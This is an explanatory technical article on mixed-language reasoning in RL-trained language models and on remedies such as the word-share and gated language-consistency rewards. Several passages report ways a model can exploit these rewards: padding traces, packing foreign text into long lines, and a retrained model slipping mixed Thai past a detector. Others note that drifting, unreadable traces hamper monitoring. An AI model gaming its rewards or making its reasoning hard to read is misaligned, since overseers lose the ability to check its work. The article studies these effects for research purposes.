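# Language-consistency rewards and other fixes for mixed-language reasoning

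## Why reinforcement learning produces mixed-language reasoning

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out its working, called a reasoning trace or chain of thought, before it gives an answer. Language mixing is the use of more than one natural language within a trace, or of a language other than the prompt's. *Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models* (Wang, Lange and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model asked in English how many of the first hundred positive integers are divisible by 3, 4 and 5. The model finds the least common multiple, 60, in English, lists the multiples of 60 in Chinese, then returns to English to conclude that only one number qualifies.

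Wang and colleagues identified the language of every line in the reasoning traces of about a dozen models and computed the entropy of the language mix, which is zero when all the lines are in one language. Mixing was most common when the prompt was in neither English nor Chinese, and it increased with the difficulty of the problem. For a 70-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, average entropy was 0.11 on elementary mathematics, 0.32 on high-school mathematics and 0.39 on college mathematics. The final answers mostly stayed in the language of the prompt.

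Many developers prefer the trace to be in one language too, usually the user's. A person who asks a question in Thai may be unable to check reasoning written in Chinese, and Dobler, Scozzafava and colleagues (2026), in *GRPO Beyond English*, cite readability as a reason for models to reason in the user's language. Readability also matters for monitoring, in which people or programs read traces for signs of error or misconduct. Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, warn that odd language in traces, a wider category than switching, can make monitoring harder. Developers have four main remedies: a reward for staying in one language, fine-tuning on readable traces before reinforcement learning, filtering of sampled traces, and a penalty for drifting away from an earlier copy of the model. Each acts at a different point in training, so it helps to know first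 how training produces the mixing.

### Outcome rewards and GRPO

In reinforcement learning, a model generates responses, a rule scores each one, and training makes the high-scoring responses more probable. An outcome reward is a score that depends only on whether the final answer is correct. It suits mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answer. Two reasoning traces that end in the same correct answer earn the same reward, whatever language they are in.

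Most of the work on language mixing uses a method called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). For each question the model samples a group of *G* responses, which receive rewards *r*₁ to *r*_G. The method then compares each response with the rest of its group. DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, give the resulting quantity, the advantage of response *i*, as

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

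where μ is the mean of the group's rewards and σ is their standard deviation. A response with a positive advantage becomes more probable and one with a negative advantage less so, in proportion to the size of the advantage and within limits that keep any one update small. If every response in the group earns the same reward, there is nothing to learn from that question.

GRPO assigns one advantage to the whole response, so it reinforces every token in a successful trace, whether or not the step containing it helped produce the right answer.

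### What happened in DeepSeek-R1-Zero

DeepSeek-R1-Zero is the best-known case. DeepSeek-AI, a Chinese company, built it by applying GRPO directly to DeepSeek-V3-Base, which had been pre-trained on web pages and books but not fine-tuned on example solutions. The reward was the equally weighted sum of a score for a correct answer and a score for format, which mainly meant putting the reasoning between designated tags. The company placed no constraints on the content of the reasoning because it wanted to observe what the model would develop without guidance. Training ran for 10,400 steps, each using 32 questions with 16 sampled responses per question.

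This worked very well by the measure that the reward tracked. Accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for strong American high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. But the traces were hard to read, and some combined English and Chinese. *DeepSeek-R1* tentatively attributes the mixing to the base model's training text, which was mostly Chinese and English. That explains which two languages appeared, but not why reinforcement learning should increase the mixing. Explaining the increase requires looking at what GRPO does with a mixed trace.

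### How a language spreads through training

In a hypothetical example, a model receives a question in Chinese and samples 16 traces. Twelve are entirely in Chinese and four switch partway into English. Three of the four mixed traces and three of the twelve Chinese ones reach the right answer. With a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, the group's mean reward is 0.375 and its standard deviation is about 0.48. Each correct trace therefore has an advantage of about +1.29 and each wrong one about −0.77. The average advantage is +0.77 for the mixed traces and −0.26 for the all-Chinese ones.

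The update makes mixed traces, including their English words, more likely, even though no part of the reward is for using English. The next time a similar question comes up, perhaps five or six of 16 traces will contain English. If those are again correct more often than the others, the share of traces containing English will rise again.

Nothing in this is peculiar to language. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, give a general account of how training spreads traits that the reward does not target. They show that the change in a trait's average level over one update equals the covariance between the trait and the factor by which the update multiplies each response's probability. This is the Price equation, which biologists use to describe natural selection. For a yes-or-no trait such as mixing, with *p* the share of traces that mix, it reduces to

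$$\Delta p = p(1-p)\,(\bar{\omega}_{\text{mixed}} - \bar{\omega}_{\text{single}})$$

where the two ω terms are the average factors for mixed and single-language traces. The formula makes two conditions plain. The trait must already occur, since nothing happens when *p* is zero, and the update must favour the traces that have it. It also has a less obvious consequence. Once every trace mixes, *p*(1−*p*) is zero again, and an outcome reward can no longer bring single-language traces back, because there are none left to compare.

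One experiment by Soubki and colleagues is a fairly close analogue, although they did not test language. They trained a small model on multiple-choice arithmetic with a suggested answer in each prompt, and rewarded only correct answers. When the suggestions were right 75% or 90% of the time, two of three training runs ended with a model that also followed almost every wrong suggestion. When they were right 10% or 25% of the time, the effect stayed near zero.

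Reinforcement learning can only reinforce a trait that already occurs in a model's outputs, and this matters in practice for work on language. Dobler and colleagues rewarded models for reasoning in a particular language only when at least 2.5% of the model's initial traces already used it.

Wu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Language as a Latent Variable for Reasoning Optimization*, tracked Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct through training with rewards only for correctness and format. Before training, 59% of its responses to Thai questions were in Chinese and 41% in Thai. After one pass through the data, 82% were in Chinese and 17% in English. The English share rose to 72% after two passes and 99.7% after three. The run was not a pure case of the mechanism, because four of every five training prompts named a randomly chosen language to reason in, but no reward favoured English. *Cross-lingual Collapse*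 (2025) likewise reports that GRPO pushes reasoning traces towards the language that dominated pre-training.

### Does reinforcement learning start the mixing?

Li, Xin and colleagues (2025) published the most detailed study of switching between English and Chinese, *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning*. They gave models from two families the 500 problems of MATH500, a standard mathematics benchmark, in both languages and counted switches, ignoring formulas and other language-neutral notation. The models trained on outcome rewards switched on at most 0.6% of problems when prompted in English, but much more often when prompted in Chinese.

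| Model | Kind of training | Chinese problems with a switch | Switches per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | Pre-training only | 14.8% | 1.98 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Fine-tuning and human feedback | 8.8% | 0.36 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | Outcome rewards | 77.4% | 7.22 |
| QwQ-32B | Outcome rewards | 29.2% | 6.20 |
| DeepSeek-V3-Base | Pre-training only | 32.2% | 9.95 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Fine-tuning and human feedback | 8.4% | 0.39 |
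| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | Outcome rewards | 10.9% | 0.21 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Outcome rewards and other stages | 27.1% | 4.39 |

Li and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning with outcome rewards triggers language mixing. They argue that fine-tuning and human feedback suppress it because the examples and preferred responses are mostly in one language. The Qwen rows in the table fit this explanation well, but the DeepSeek rows fit it less well. DeepSeek-R1-Zero should be the cleanest test because it is the only model in the table that went straight from pre-training to reinforcement learning, yet it mixed languages on barely more problems than DeepSeek-V3 did. The natural comparison for DeepSeek-R1-Zero is DeepSeek-V3-Base, but Li and colleagues excluded that model because it tends to ramble.

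Li and colleagues also found less mixing in DeepSeek-R1-Zero than in DeepSeek-R1, the opposite of what one would expect from DeepSeek-AI's account. They suggest that their decoding method may be responsible, because they always took the most probable next token. Training also samples less probable tokens, so it can produce language switches that their method would miss. The comparison also depends on how mixing is measured. DeepSeek-R1-Zero switched far less often than DeepSeek-R1 but wrote a larger share of its tokens in the other language (0.82% against 0.38%), which suggests a few long passages rather than many stray words. Li and colleagues call their claim about training stages preliminary, which seems right, since most of the public models went through several kinds of training.

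Comparing checkpoints from a single training run is a better test, because the amount of reinforcement learning is the main thing that changes between them. Li and colleagues gave English problems to successive checkpoints of Tina-Open-RS1, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with GRPO. The share of responses that mixed languages rose from 25% at the start to 66% at step 400, 86% at step 1,200 and 100% by step 1,800, with one dip between steps 400 and 1,200. *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Small LLMs* (2025) describes a similar drift in the same underlying model, which began to produce other languages after 150 to 200 steps even though the prompts asked for English only.

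If this mechanism is right, mixed responses should score higher than single-language ones at the same checkpoints. They scored 0.44 against 0.28 at the start and 0.68 against 0.44 at step 800. At step 1,200 the order reversed, with 0.56 for mixed responses and 0.61 for the rest, although Li and colleagues write that mixed responses scored higher "consistently". If the mechanism were the only cause, mixing should then have begun to fall, but it rose to 100%. The reversal may be noise, because every reported share is a multiple of 1/64. That suggests as few as 64 responses per checkpoint, in which case only nine at step 1,200 were in a single language. The early results therefore support the mechanism, but something else may also have contributed to the later rise in mixing.

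### Are mixed traces really correct more often?

Mixed traces could score higher for reasons other than the mixing itself. To test whether mixing helps, Li and colleagues blocked all English words while QwQ-32B-Preview, which mixed languages more than any other model in their table, answered Chinese prompts. Accuracy on MATH500 fell by a statistically significant 5.6 percentage points. The same restriction improved accuracy on 118 fill-in-the-blank questions from the Gaokao, China's college entrance examination. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to the model's greater strength in Chinese on this kind of problem, for which most of the training text would have been Chinese.

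The 5.6-point figure probably overstates the benefit of mixing. Blocking words forces a model to write something it would not otherwise have written, which can itself hurt performance, as Li and colleagues acknowledge. The test also used a finished model that had already learned to mix. The spread of mixing depends on how useful mixed traces are early in training, when the benefit could be larger or smaller.

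In a finer-grained test, Li and colleagues compared outcomes with and without a language switch at 2,670 points in traces for the Gaokao questions. The model made some of these switches itself, and the researchers forced the others. Switching made no difference to whether the answer was correct in about 76% of cases, turned a wrong answer into a right one in 14%, and did the opposite in 10%. On average, then, switching helped only slightly, but GRPO compares responses over thousands of steps, so a small, steady advantage could be enough for training to reinforce it.

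Some switches have an obvious rationale. For example, the English word "undefined" is less ambiguous than its Chinese equivalents and takes the model one token instead of two. Other switches bring in the English name of a theorem. Sometimes the model changes language entirely after getting stuck, but it often still fails.

Switching languages appears to help much more when the prompt is in a language the model handles poorly. Wang and colleagues restricted which script three models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 could use to reason about logic puzzles. With Hindi prompts, forcing the reasoning into Latin script raised accuracy by 44% to 115% in relative terms. For Arabic, Hindi and Japanese, reasoning in the prompt's own script gave the worst results. In these cases, a trace that leaves the prompt's language is more likely to be correct, so it would receive a positive advantage within a group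 of sampled traces. The evidence for the mechanism is therefore strongest for languages like these. It is thinner and partly contradictory for switching between English and Chinese, as Wang and colleagues cite earlier work on logic puzzles in which traces without mixing were more accurate.

A trace may become hard to read even when this brings no gain in accuracy. Sullivan and Koller prove that training on outcome rewards places no bound on how far a model's language can drift, while supervised fine-tuning does. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) concludes that rewarding correct answers is not enough to ensure reasoning that an outside checker can follow to the same answer.

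### Where the four remedies act

DeepSeek-AI responded to the language mixing in DeepSeek-R1-Zero by training a second model, DeepSeek-R1, from the same base in four stages. This training used all four remedies.

| Stage | What DeepSeek-AI did | Remedy at work |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Cold start | Fine-tuned the base model on thousands of traces rewritten to be readable | Fine-tuning on readable traces |
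| 2. First reinforcement learning | Ran GRPO with an added reward for the share of words in the target language, the language that the trace is supposed to be in | Language-consistency reward; drift penalty |
| 3. Rejection sampling | Sampled many responses, discarded wrong answers and mixed-language traces, and fine-tuned on about 600,000 of the remainder plus 200,000 other examples | Filtering |
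| 4. Second reinforcement learning | Ran GRPO again on reasoning and general tasks, with the language reward still in place | Language-consistency reward; drift penalty |

Unlike the other three, the drift penalty, known as a KL penalty, was not new. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's training had used the same penalty at the same strength, and its traces still mixed languages.

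## The word-share reward in DeepSeek-R1

DeepSeek-AI added a reward to DeepSeek-R1's training to reduce language mixing. The reward is a simple ratio, so its effect on training is fairly easy to work out. Other researchers have since tested similar rewards on smaller models and in more languages.

### The formula

*DeepSeek-R1* defines the reward as the proportion of words in the reasoning trace that belong to the target language:

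$$R_{\text{language}} = \frac{\text{number of target-language words}}{\text{number of words}}$$

A trace written entirely in the target language earns 1, and a trace with three foreign words in every ten earns 0.7. DeepSeek-AI used the reward in both reinforcement learning stages, "directly adding it to the final reward". If a correct answer earns 1, a trace entirely in the target language adds as much reward as a correct answer. The reward also applied to tasks without a checkable answer, such as writing, where a reward model (a model that predicts which responses people would prefer) replaced the correctness check.

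Neither the paper nor the supplement to its *Nature* version, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025), specifies how to count words. Chinese has no spaces between words, so a program has to decide where one ends and the next begins. Traces about mathematics and programming also contain many symbols, variable names and proper names, and it is unclear whether these count as words in any language.

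These choices can change the reward a lot. For example, a Chinese trace about a programming problem might contain 60 Chinese words, written with 100 characters, and 20 function names in Latin letters. If the function names count as English words, the trace earns 60/80, or 0.75. If each Chinese character also counts as a word, the trace earns 100/120, or 0.83. If function names are ignored, the trace earns 1. The ratio would also rise if the model padded the trace with Chinese words.

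### What the reward does inside GRPO

Suppose a model samples four responses to a question. A correct answer gets a reward of 1 and a wrong one gets 0. Two of the responses have mixed-language reasoning traces, each with 70% of its words in the target language. All four responses get the same format score, so it cancels out.

| Response | Word share | Total reward | Advantage | Advantage without the language reward |
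|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, one language | 100% | 2.0 | +1.25 | +1.00 |
| Correct, mixed | 70% | 1.7 | +0.67 | +1.00 |
| Wrong, one language | 100% | 1.0 | −0.67 | −1.00 |
| Wrong, mixed | 70% | 0.7 | −1.25 | −1.00 |

The mean reward is 1.35 and the standard deviation is about 0.52. The correct mixed trace still has a positive advantage, so the update makes it more likely, including its foreign words, although the language reward weakens this reinforcement. The update also suppresses the wrong mixed trace more strongly than it would without the language reward. The average advantage is −0.29 for the mixed traces and +0.29 for the others, so mixing should become less common. Mixing lowers the word share here without improving accuracy.

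When the responses to a question are all correct or all wrong, only the language reward affects what the model learns from it. Suppose all four responses are correct, with three traces entirely in the target language and the fourth 70% in it, so that the rewards are 2.0, 2.0, 2.0 and 1.7. The mixed trace has an advantage of −1.73 and the others +0.58. With a reward for correctness alone, the model would learn nothing from the question.

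In this situation, the amount of language mixing in the fourth trace makes no difference. Even if 99% of its words were in the target language, the advantages would still be −1.73 and +0.58, because dividing by the standard deviation rescales any remaining difference. For the same reason, reducing the weight of the language reward would not help. A correct answer with a single foreign term can thus receive a more negative advantage than the wrong, heavily mixed answer in the table. This makes the missing counting rules more important, since a program that mistakes a function name for an English word could produce the same effect.

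*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) shows that GRPO has this problem whenever developers add several rewards together. With two responses and two yes-or-no rewards, totals of 0 and 1 lead to the same advantages as totals of 0 and 2. The paper also found that when one goal is much easier than another, models often maximise the easy one whatever its weight. It did not test language, but staying in one language is probably easier than solving competition problems. One solution is a gate, which gives the easier reward only when the response meets the harder goal.

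Some developers leave out the division by the standard deviation. Liu and colleagues note that DeepSeek-AI did so for its later model DeepSeek-V3.2. The penalty for a stray word is then only as large as the word's small share of the trace. However, when Liu and colleagues left out the division while training a model to use software tools, the model learned to make correct calls about as well as it did with the division but didn't reliably learn the required format.

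### When mixing still pays

Whether mixing spreads depends on the average reward of mixed and single-language traces. Let *a* be the proportion of traces that reach the right answer, *s* their average word share and *w* the weight of the language reward. The average reward is then *a* + *ws*. Within a group, GRPO subtracts the same mean from every reward and divides by the same standard deviation. Mixed traces therefore have the higher average advantage exactly when they have the higher average reward, which happens when

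$$a_{\text{mixed}} - a_{\text{single}} > w\,(s_{\text{single}} - s_{\text{mixed}})$$

Mixing languages raises the average reward when the gain in accuracy exceeds the weight times the drop in the target language's share of words. With DeepSeek-AI's weight of 1, traces that are 70% in the target language get a higher average reward than single-language traces only if they are correct more than 30 percentage points more often.

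In the earlier hypothetical Chinese question with 16 sampled traces, the mixed traces were right 50 percentage points more often than the Chinese ones. If the mixed traces were 70% Chinese, they would lose 0.3 in language reward and gain 0.5 in accuracy, so mixing would still become more common. If they were only 40% Chinese, they would lose 0.6 in language reward, and mixing would decline.

At a weight of 1, switching languages completely can never raise the total reward, because accuracy would have to improve by more than 100 percentage points. Using one foreign word in a hundred raises the total reward if accuracy improves by more than one point. This small penalty may be why DeepSeek-R1 still switched languages on 27% of Chinese problems when Li and colleagues tested it. Only 0.38% of its tokens were in the other language, so the switches would have reduced the reward very little.

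The rule is exact only within a single group. Across a whole training run, dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to questions whose responses differ only in language, so the overall pressure against mixing is usually stronger than one would expect from the rule.

### DeepSeek-AI's own test

DeepSeek-AI measured the reward's effect by training a model with and without it. The *Nature* supplement reports the results for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model that the company had fine-tuned on data from the DeepSeek-R1 project. Language consistency gradually declined over about 5,000 training steps without the reward but remained stable with it. The two runs had comparable accuracy on AIME problems, but the run with the reward was slightly less accurate on LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming problems. DeepSeek-AI considered this loss reasonable in exchange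 for more readable traces.

The supplement does not explain the difference between mathematics and programming. One possibility is that programming relies more on English terms, which would lower a Chinese trace's reward under some counting rules.

This was a mild test of the reward. The plot of language consistency covers only 0.86 to 1.00, so the model apparently kept at least 86% of its words in the target language even without the reward. With so little to correct, the reward would not be expected to lower performance much.

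The comparison also covers only this small model. The full-size DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.0% on the 2024 AIME after the first reinforcement learning stage, against 77.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. But DeepSeek-R1 had also gone through the cold start, so the difference does not isolate the effect of the language reward.

DeepSeek-AI acknowledges that it optimised DeepSeek-R1 for Chinese and English and that the model may reason in English when a question is in another language. The company's test therefore provides little evidence about how much the reward would reduce performance in languages that a model handles less well.

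### Ukrainian: half of the gain lost

*When Verifiable Rewards Switch the Language* (2025), also known as *Cross-lingual Collapse*, describes a more demanding test. The researchers trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO on a Ukrainian translation of GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems. Unlike DeepSeek-AI, they explain how they counted words. They removed formulas and symbols, then sorted the remaining words by script. This works well for telling Ukrainian from English, but it could not tell German from English because both use the Latin script.

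Rewarding only correct answers raised accuracy from 53.8% to 70.9%, but the share of Ukrainian words in the traces fell from 82.9% to 0.3%. Most of that drop happened between steps 100 and 250, when accuracy rose fastest. Adding the word share to the reward with a weight of 0.5 kept the traces 81.6% Ukrainian, but accuracy reached only 62.5%. The language reward therefore lowered final accuracy by 8.4 percentage points, about half of the gain from rewarding correct answers alone.

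The break-even rule correctly predicts that the model would stay in Ukrainian. Switching to English would have lowered the language reward by about 0.41 and raised accuracy by only 0.084. By the same arithmetic, switching should have lowered the total reward at any language-reward weight above about 0.1, at least by the end of training.

The researchers also tried other ways of keeping the model in Ukrainian, some of which changed how it sampled traces during training. Lowering the temperature makes unlikely tokens rarer, and lowering a setting called top-p rules out the least likely ones. Both make the model less likely to try reasoning in English and have that reinforced.

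| Training method | Accuracy on Ukrainian GSM8K | Ukrainian words |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness reward only | 70.9% | 0.3% |
| Word-share reward, weight 0.5 | 62.5% | 81.6% |
| Fixed bonus for traces at least half in Ukrainian | 62.1% | 85.0% |
| Discarding and resampling mostly English traces | 63.8% | 88.0% |
| Top-p lowered from 1.0 to 0.8 | 64.2% | 81.9% |
| Top-p lowered from 1.0 to 0.6 | 63.5% | 80.6% |
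| Temperature lowered from 1.0 to 0.8 | 65.6% | 81.2% |
| Training in Ukrainian, Korean, Chinese and English | 63.5% | 79.6% |

These methods work in quite different ways, but all ended with an accuracy of 62% to 66% and traces that were about 80% to 88% Ukrainian. This suggests that most of the loss comes from keeping the model's reasoning out of English, whatever the method. The differences among the methods are too small to rank them with confidence. *When Verifiable Rewards Switch the Language* describes the sampling changes as less effective than the language reward, even though its own figures show that lowering the temperature gave three points more accuracy than the reward did, with almost the same share of Ukrainian.

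The word-share reward also did not make the traces more Ukrainian than they were before training. In models that mostly keep to the target language, the researchers attribute leftover English to technical terms and headings such as "Step 1". The headings may survive because, when every response in a group uses the same ones in English, all of them lose the same amount of reward and the penalty does not change how GRPO ranks them.

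### German and Chinese: separating the reward from the language

In *Beyond English-Centric Training*, Huang, Ding and colleagues (2025) report an experiment that helps separate the effect of the reward from the effect of the language. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Base with GRPO on mathematics problems in either Chinese or German. For each language, they did one run with no language constraint, one with a prompt telling the model which language to use, and one with both the prompt and a consistency reward. Correctness and consistency each made up half of the total reward, the same balance as in DeepSeek-AI's sum. They do not give a formula for consistency, so their reward may not have been a word share.

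They then tested the models on a multilingual version of MATH500. The table shows the results for problems in the language of training.

| Training language | Constraint | Language consistency | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | None | 0.0% | 61.3% |
| Chinese | Prompt | 99.6% | 53.3% |
| Chinese | Prompt and reward | 99.8% | 56.2% |
| German | None | 0.0% | 60.7% |
| German | Prompt | 0.0% | 60.8% |
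| German | Prompt and reward | 99.9% | 49.3% |

In both languages, accuracy fell when the model's reasoning changed language. For Chinese, the prompt alone made the model reason in Chinese, and accuracy fell by 8 points. Adding the reward changed the language little further, and accuracy recovered slightly. For German, the prompt changed neither the language nor the accuracy. Only the reward made the model reason in German, and accuracy then fell by 11.5 points. Huang and colleagues write that consistency rewards reduce accuracy more than prompts do, but this is true only of their German run.

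Huang and colleagues also gave Chinese and English problems to the model trained on German ones. On the Chinese problems, its accuracy fell as it reasoned in Chinese more often. With no constraint, it reasoned in Chinese on 4.8% of them and got 61.4% right. With the prompt, the figures were 52.4% and 56.0%, and with both the prompt and the reward they were 99.8% and 51.9%.

On English problems, by contrast, the model reasoned in English in all three runs, and its accuracy stayed between 62% and 64%. The reward lowered accuracy on problems that the model would otherwise have solved in a different language, but it does not seem to have damaged the model's general mathematical ability.

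Huang and colleagues print one full German example, a problem about the profit from a bake sale. The unconstrained model reasons in English, leaving a few nouns such as *Kekse* (biscuits) in German, and gets the correct answer of 78 dollars. The model trained with the reward stays in German but miscalculates the income from both the biscuits and the cupcakes and gets 76.

Much of the loss seems to be in reliability, since the model could still solve most of the same problems in German, but less consistently. When a problem counted as solved if any of six attempts was correct, the unconstrained German run scored 76.4% and the run with the reward scored 72.9%, which narrowed the gap from 11.4 points to 3.5.

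### What sets the size of the accuracy loss

If the loss comes from the change of language, it should depend on how much better the model reasons in the language it would otherwise use than in the target language. The reward should cause almost no loss when the model would have used the target language anyway.

The Korean experiments in *When Verifiable Rewards Switch the Language* fit this account. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct still wrote about 94% of its words in Korean after training on Korean GSM8K without a language reward. Adding the reward lowered its accuracy on a Korean general-knowledge test only from 31.5% to 31.0%. But these scores are not far above the 25% expected from guessing on four-option questions, so the test might have missed a larger effect.

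Training on harder problems can make a model more accurate but less likely to reason in the target language. When the researchers added harder problems to the Korean training data, accuracy on GSM8K rose from 43.1% to 47.5%, while the share of Korean words fell from 94.0% to 14.5%. On MATH500, which is more difficult, accuracy rose from 27.1% to 46.7%, and the Korean share fell from 86.5% to 2.1%.

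Some of that improvement must come from practice on harder problems, whatever the language. The researchers also fine-tuned the same model on Korean solutions, which kept its traces about 94% Korean. Adding the harder problems to this fine-tuning raised accuracy on MATH500 by about 7 points, compared with almost 20 in the reinforcement learning runs. The two kinds of training are not strictly comparable, but the difference suggests that switching to English helped considerably on difficult problems. The researchers did not combine the language reward with the harder problems, where one would expect it to lower accuracy the most.

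The gap also depends on how the developer trained the original model. OLMo-2-7B, whose training text was mostly English, switched almost entirely to English when the researchers trained it on Chinese problems. The share of test problems it could solve in English but not in Chinese fell from 35.8% to 9.9%. The model appears to have improved at Chinese problems largely by applying an ability it already had in English, which a reward for reasoning in Chinese would prevent. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which had more multilingual training, kept over 90% of its words in Chinese under the same conditions, so there would have been much less switching to English for the reward to prevent.

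The largest study of the question, by Dobler and colleagues, found smaller losses. They trained nine models of up to 8 billion parameters in 11 languages, rewarding them for reasoning either in English or in the language of the prompt. On the languages used in training, rewarding English gave an average advantage of 1.3 to 4.1 percentage points over rewarding the prompt's language, depending on the model. The advantage was larger for Bengali, Telugu and Swahili than for French, Chinese, Japanese or German. When they trained on all the languages at once, the advantage was 6.6 points.

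When Dobler and colleagues rewarded reasoning in English, two of the models kept reasoning in the prompt's language for a few languages. Their accuracy was then close to that of models rewarded for using the prompt's language. Where the English reward did change the reasoning language, accuracy improved. As in the experiments by Huang and colleagues, accuracy varied with the language the model actually used.

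Dobler and colleagues suggest that earlier studies found larger losses partly because they gave models little or no training in the target language. They also point out that Huang and colleagues combined their reward with prompts that forced a language, and tested few models and languages. The prompt does not convincingly explain the German result, since the prompt alone had no effect in German. Differences in the tasks may matter more. Dobler and colleagues trained mainly on computer-generated puzzles and made them harder only as the model improved, so English may have offered less of an advantage.

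Their averages also leave out some of the hardest cases, because they did not reward a model for using a language it almost never used to begin with. Even among the combinations they tested, the loss was sometimes severe. When they rewarded Gemma-3-1b-it, a small Google model, for reasoning in Swahili, it became worse at easy mathematics than it had been before training. With the same Swahili problems but a reward for reasoning in English, it improved substantially.

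## Detectors, gates and rising thresholds

DeepSeek-AI's reward counts words and adds the result to the score for a correct answer. Later designs change how language is measured, how the result is combined with the answer score, or both. They may measure language by the line or over the whole response, or compare the trace with a written solution in the target language. They may also reward language only when the answer is correct, use it as a gate, or raise the amount of target language required during training. These choices can determine whether a model keeps to the target language at all.

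### Measuring one trace in three ways

Suppose a user asks a model in French how many positive divisors 36 has. The model writes the following trace and then gives the correct answer, 9.

1. On cherche le nombre de diviseurs positifs de 36.
2. On commence par le décomposer en facteurs premiers.
3. 36 = 2² × 3²
4. Chaque diviseur contient donc une puissance de 2 et une puissance de 3.
5. Pour 2, on peut choisir un exposant de 0, 1 ou 2.
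6. Pour 3, on a les mêmes possibilités.
7. So there are three choices for the exponent of 2 and three for the exponent of 3, which combine freely.
8. Multiplying these gives us 3 × 3 = 9 divisors in total.
9. La liste est 1, 2, 3, 4, 6, 9, 12, 18, 36.
10. Il y a donc neuf diviseurs.

Fifty of the 75 words are French, so the word share is 67%.

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Multilingual Reasoning Transfer via Progressive Code-Switching*, count lines instead:

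$$\text{line share} = \frac{\text{lines in the target language}}{\text{lines in any natural language}}$$

They delete the mathematics from each line and run langdetect, a free language-identification program, on the rest. Line 3 contains only mathematics, so it is not counted. Seven of the other nine lines are French, so the line share is 78%.

The line share is higher than the word share because line 7, with 18 English words, counts the same as line 9, with three French words. A model could therefore raise its score by packing its English into a few long lines. Wang, Liu and colleagues looked for this in their trained model. In four of five languages, its longest lines were longer than those of a model trained with a whole-response reward (223 tokens against 184 in French, for example). But langdetect assigned at least 96.7% of these lines to the target language, and a second model used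 as a judge found mixed languages in at most 1.6%. Very short lines, such as "La liste est", are a different problem because they give a detector little text to classify.

The third option is to run the detector once on the whole trace. It would probably label this one French, and the model would receive no penalty for the two English lines. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence in *Think Natively* of how much a whole-response check misses. They used langdetect in training a 1.5-billion-parameter model called M-Thinker, and it accepted at least 98% of the trained model's responses in Japanese, Korean and Thai. People who read the model's responses to 20 questions in each language found mixing in 30% of the Japanese responses, 45% of the Korean and 55% of the Thai. For the 7-billion-parameter version, the figures were 0%, 5% and 25%. Zhang and colleagues consider the detector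 robust enough to guide training, which seems fair for the larger model but generous for the smaller one.

### Three ways to combine language with correctness

The French company Mistral used a whole-response check to train its first reasoning model, Magistral. According to *Magistral* (2025), early runs without language constraints often mixed English, Chinese and Russian. Mistral translated 10% of its English training problems into six other languages and told the model to write in the user's language. For each response, a program removed formulas and code from the problem, the trace and the answer, and fastText, a trained classifier, labelled the language of each part. A response in the wrong format earned 0. Otherwise, apart from a small penalty for excessive length, the reward was

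$$R = 0.1 + 0.9\,C + 0.1\,L$$

where *C* is 1 for a correct answer and *L* is 1 if all three parts have the same label.

M-Thinker's reward uses language as a gate:

$$R = \begin{cases} -1 & \text{if the language or format is wrong} \\ C\,(1 + J) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

To pass, the trace and the answer must each contain only the language of the question, as far as the detector can tell. *J* is a score from 0 to 1 that compares the trace with a correct English trace by the same model. The judge, DeepSeek-V3, lists the key intermediate results in the English trace, such as equations and calculated values, and works out what proportion have a mathematical equivalent in the other trace. If three of four results match, a correct answer earns 1.75. The judge can therefore reward good mathematics however the model words it, but it does not check the language, so a mixed trace that the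 detector misses can still earn the full 2. Wang, Liu and colleagues found a retrained M-Thinker exploiting this in Thai.

Progressive Code-Switching, the method of Wang, Liu and colleagues, takes its name from the linguists' term for alternating between languages. It pays a bonus when the line share reaches a threshold τ, but only if the answer is correct:

$$R = \begin{cases} 1.1 & \text{correct, line share at least } \tau \\ 1 & \text{correct, line share below } \tau \\ 0.1 & \text{wrong answer} \\ 0 & \text{wrong format or heavy repetition} \end{cases}$$

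The table shows what the divisor trace would earn under each design, next to three variants of it.

| Design | Trace as written | All in French | All in English | All in French, wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magistral | 1.1 if labelled French, otherwise 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| M-Thinker | 1 to 2 if only French is detected, otherwise −1 | 1 to 2 | −1 | 0 |
| Progressive Code-Switching, τ = 50% | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
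| Progressive Code-Switching, τ = 95% | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 0.1 |

Only M-Thinker rewards a wrong answer in French more than a correct one in English. Its reward is also the most sensitive to the detector, because a single classification of two English lines can change the reward by up to three points. Progressive Code-Switching counts the trace as a success at a 50% threshold. At 95%, the trace scores no higher than one entirely in English, despite its seven French lines.

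### When a small bonus is enough

The break-even rule for the word-share reward also applies to Magistral, with different numbers. A correct answer adds 0.9 and the right language adds 0.1, so a complete switch to English raises the average reward only if it improves accuracy by more than about 11 percentage points. On translated versions of the 2024 AIME, Magistral Medium scored 4.3 to 9.9 points lower than on the English original. If that gap approximates the gain from reasoning in English, switching would not have raised the average reward, which may be why such a small bonus was enough. *Magistral* describes the remaining mixing as minimal but gives no measurement of it.

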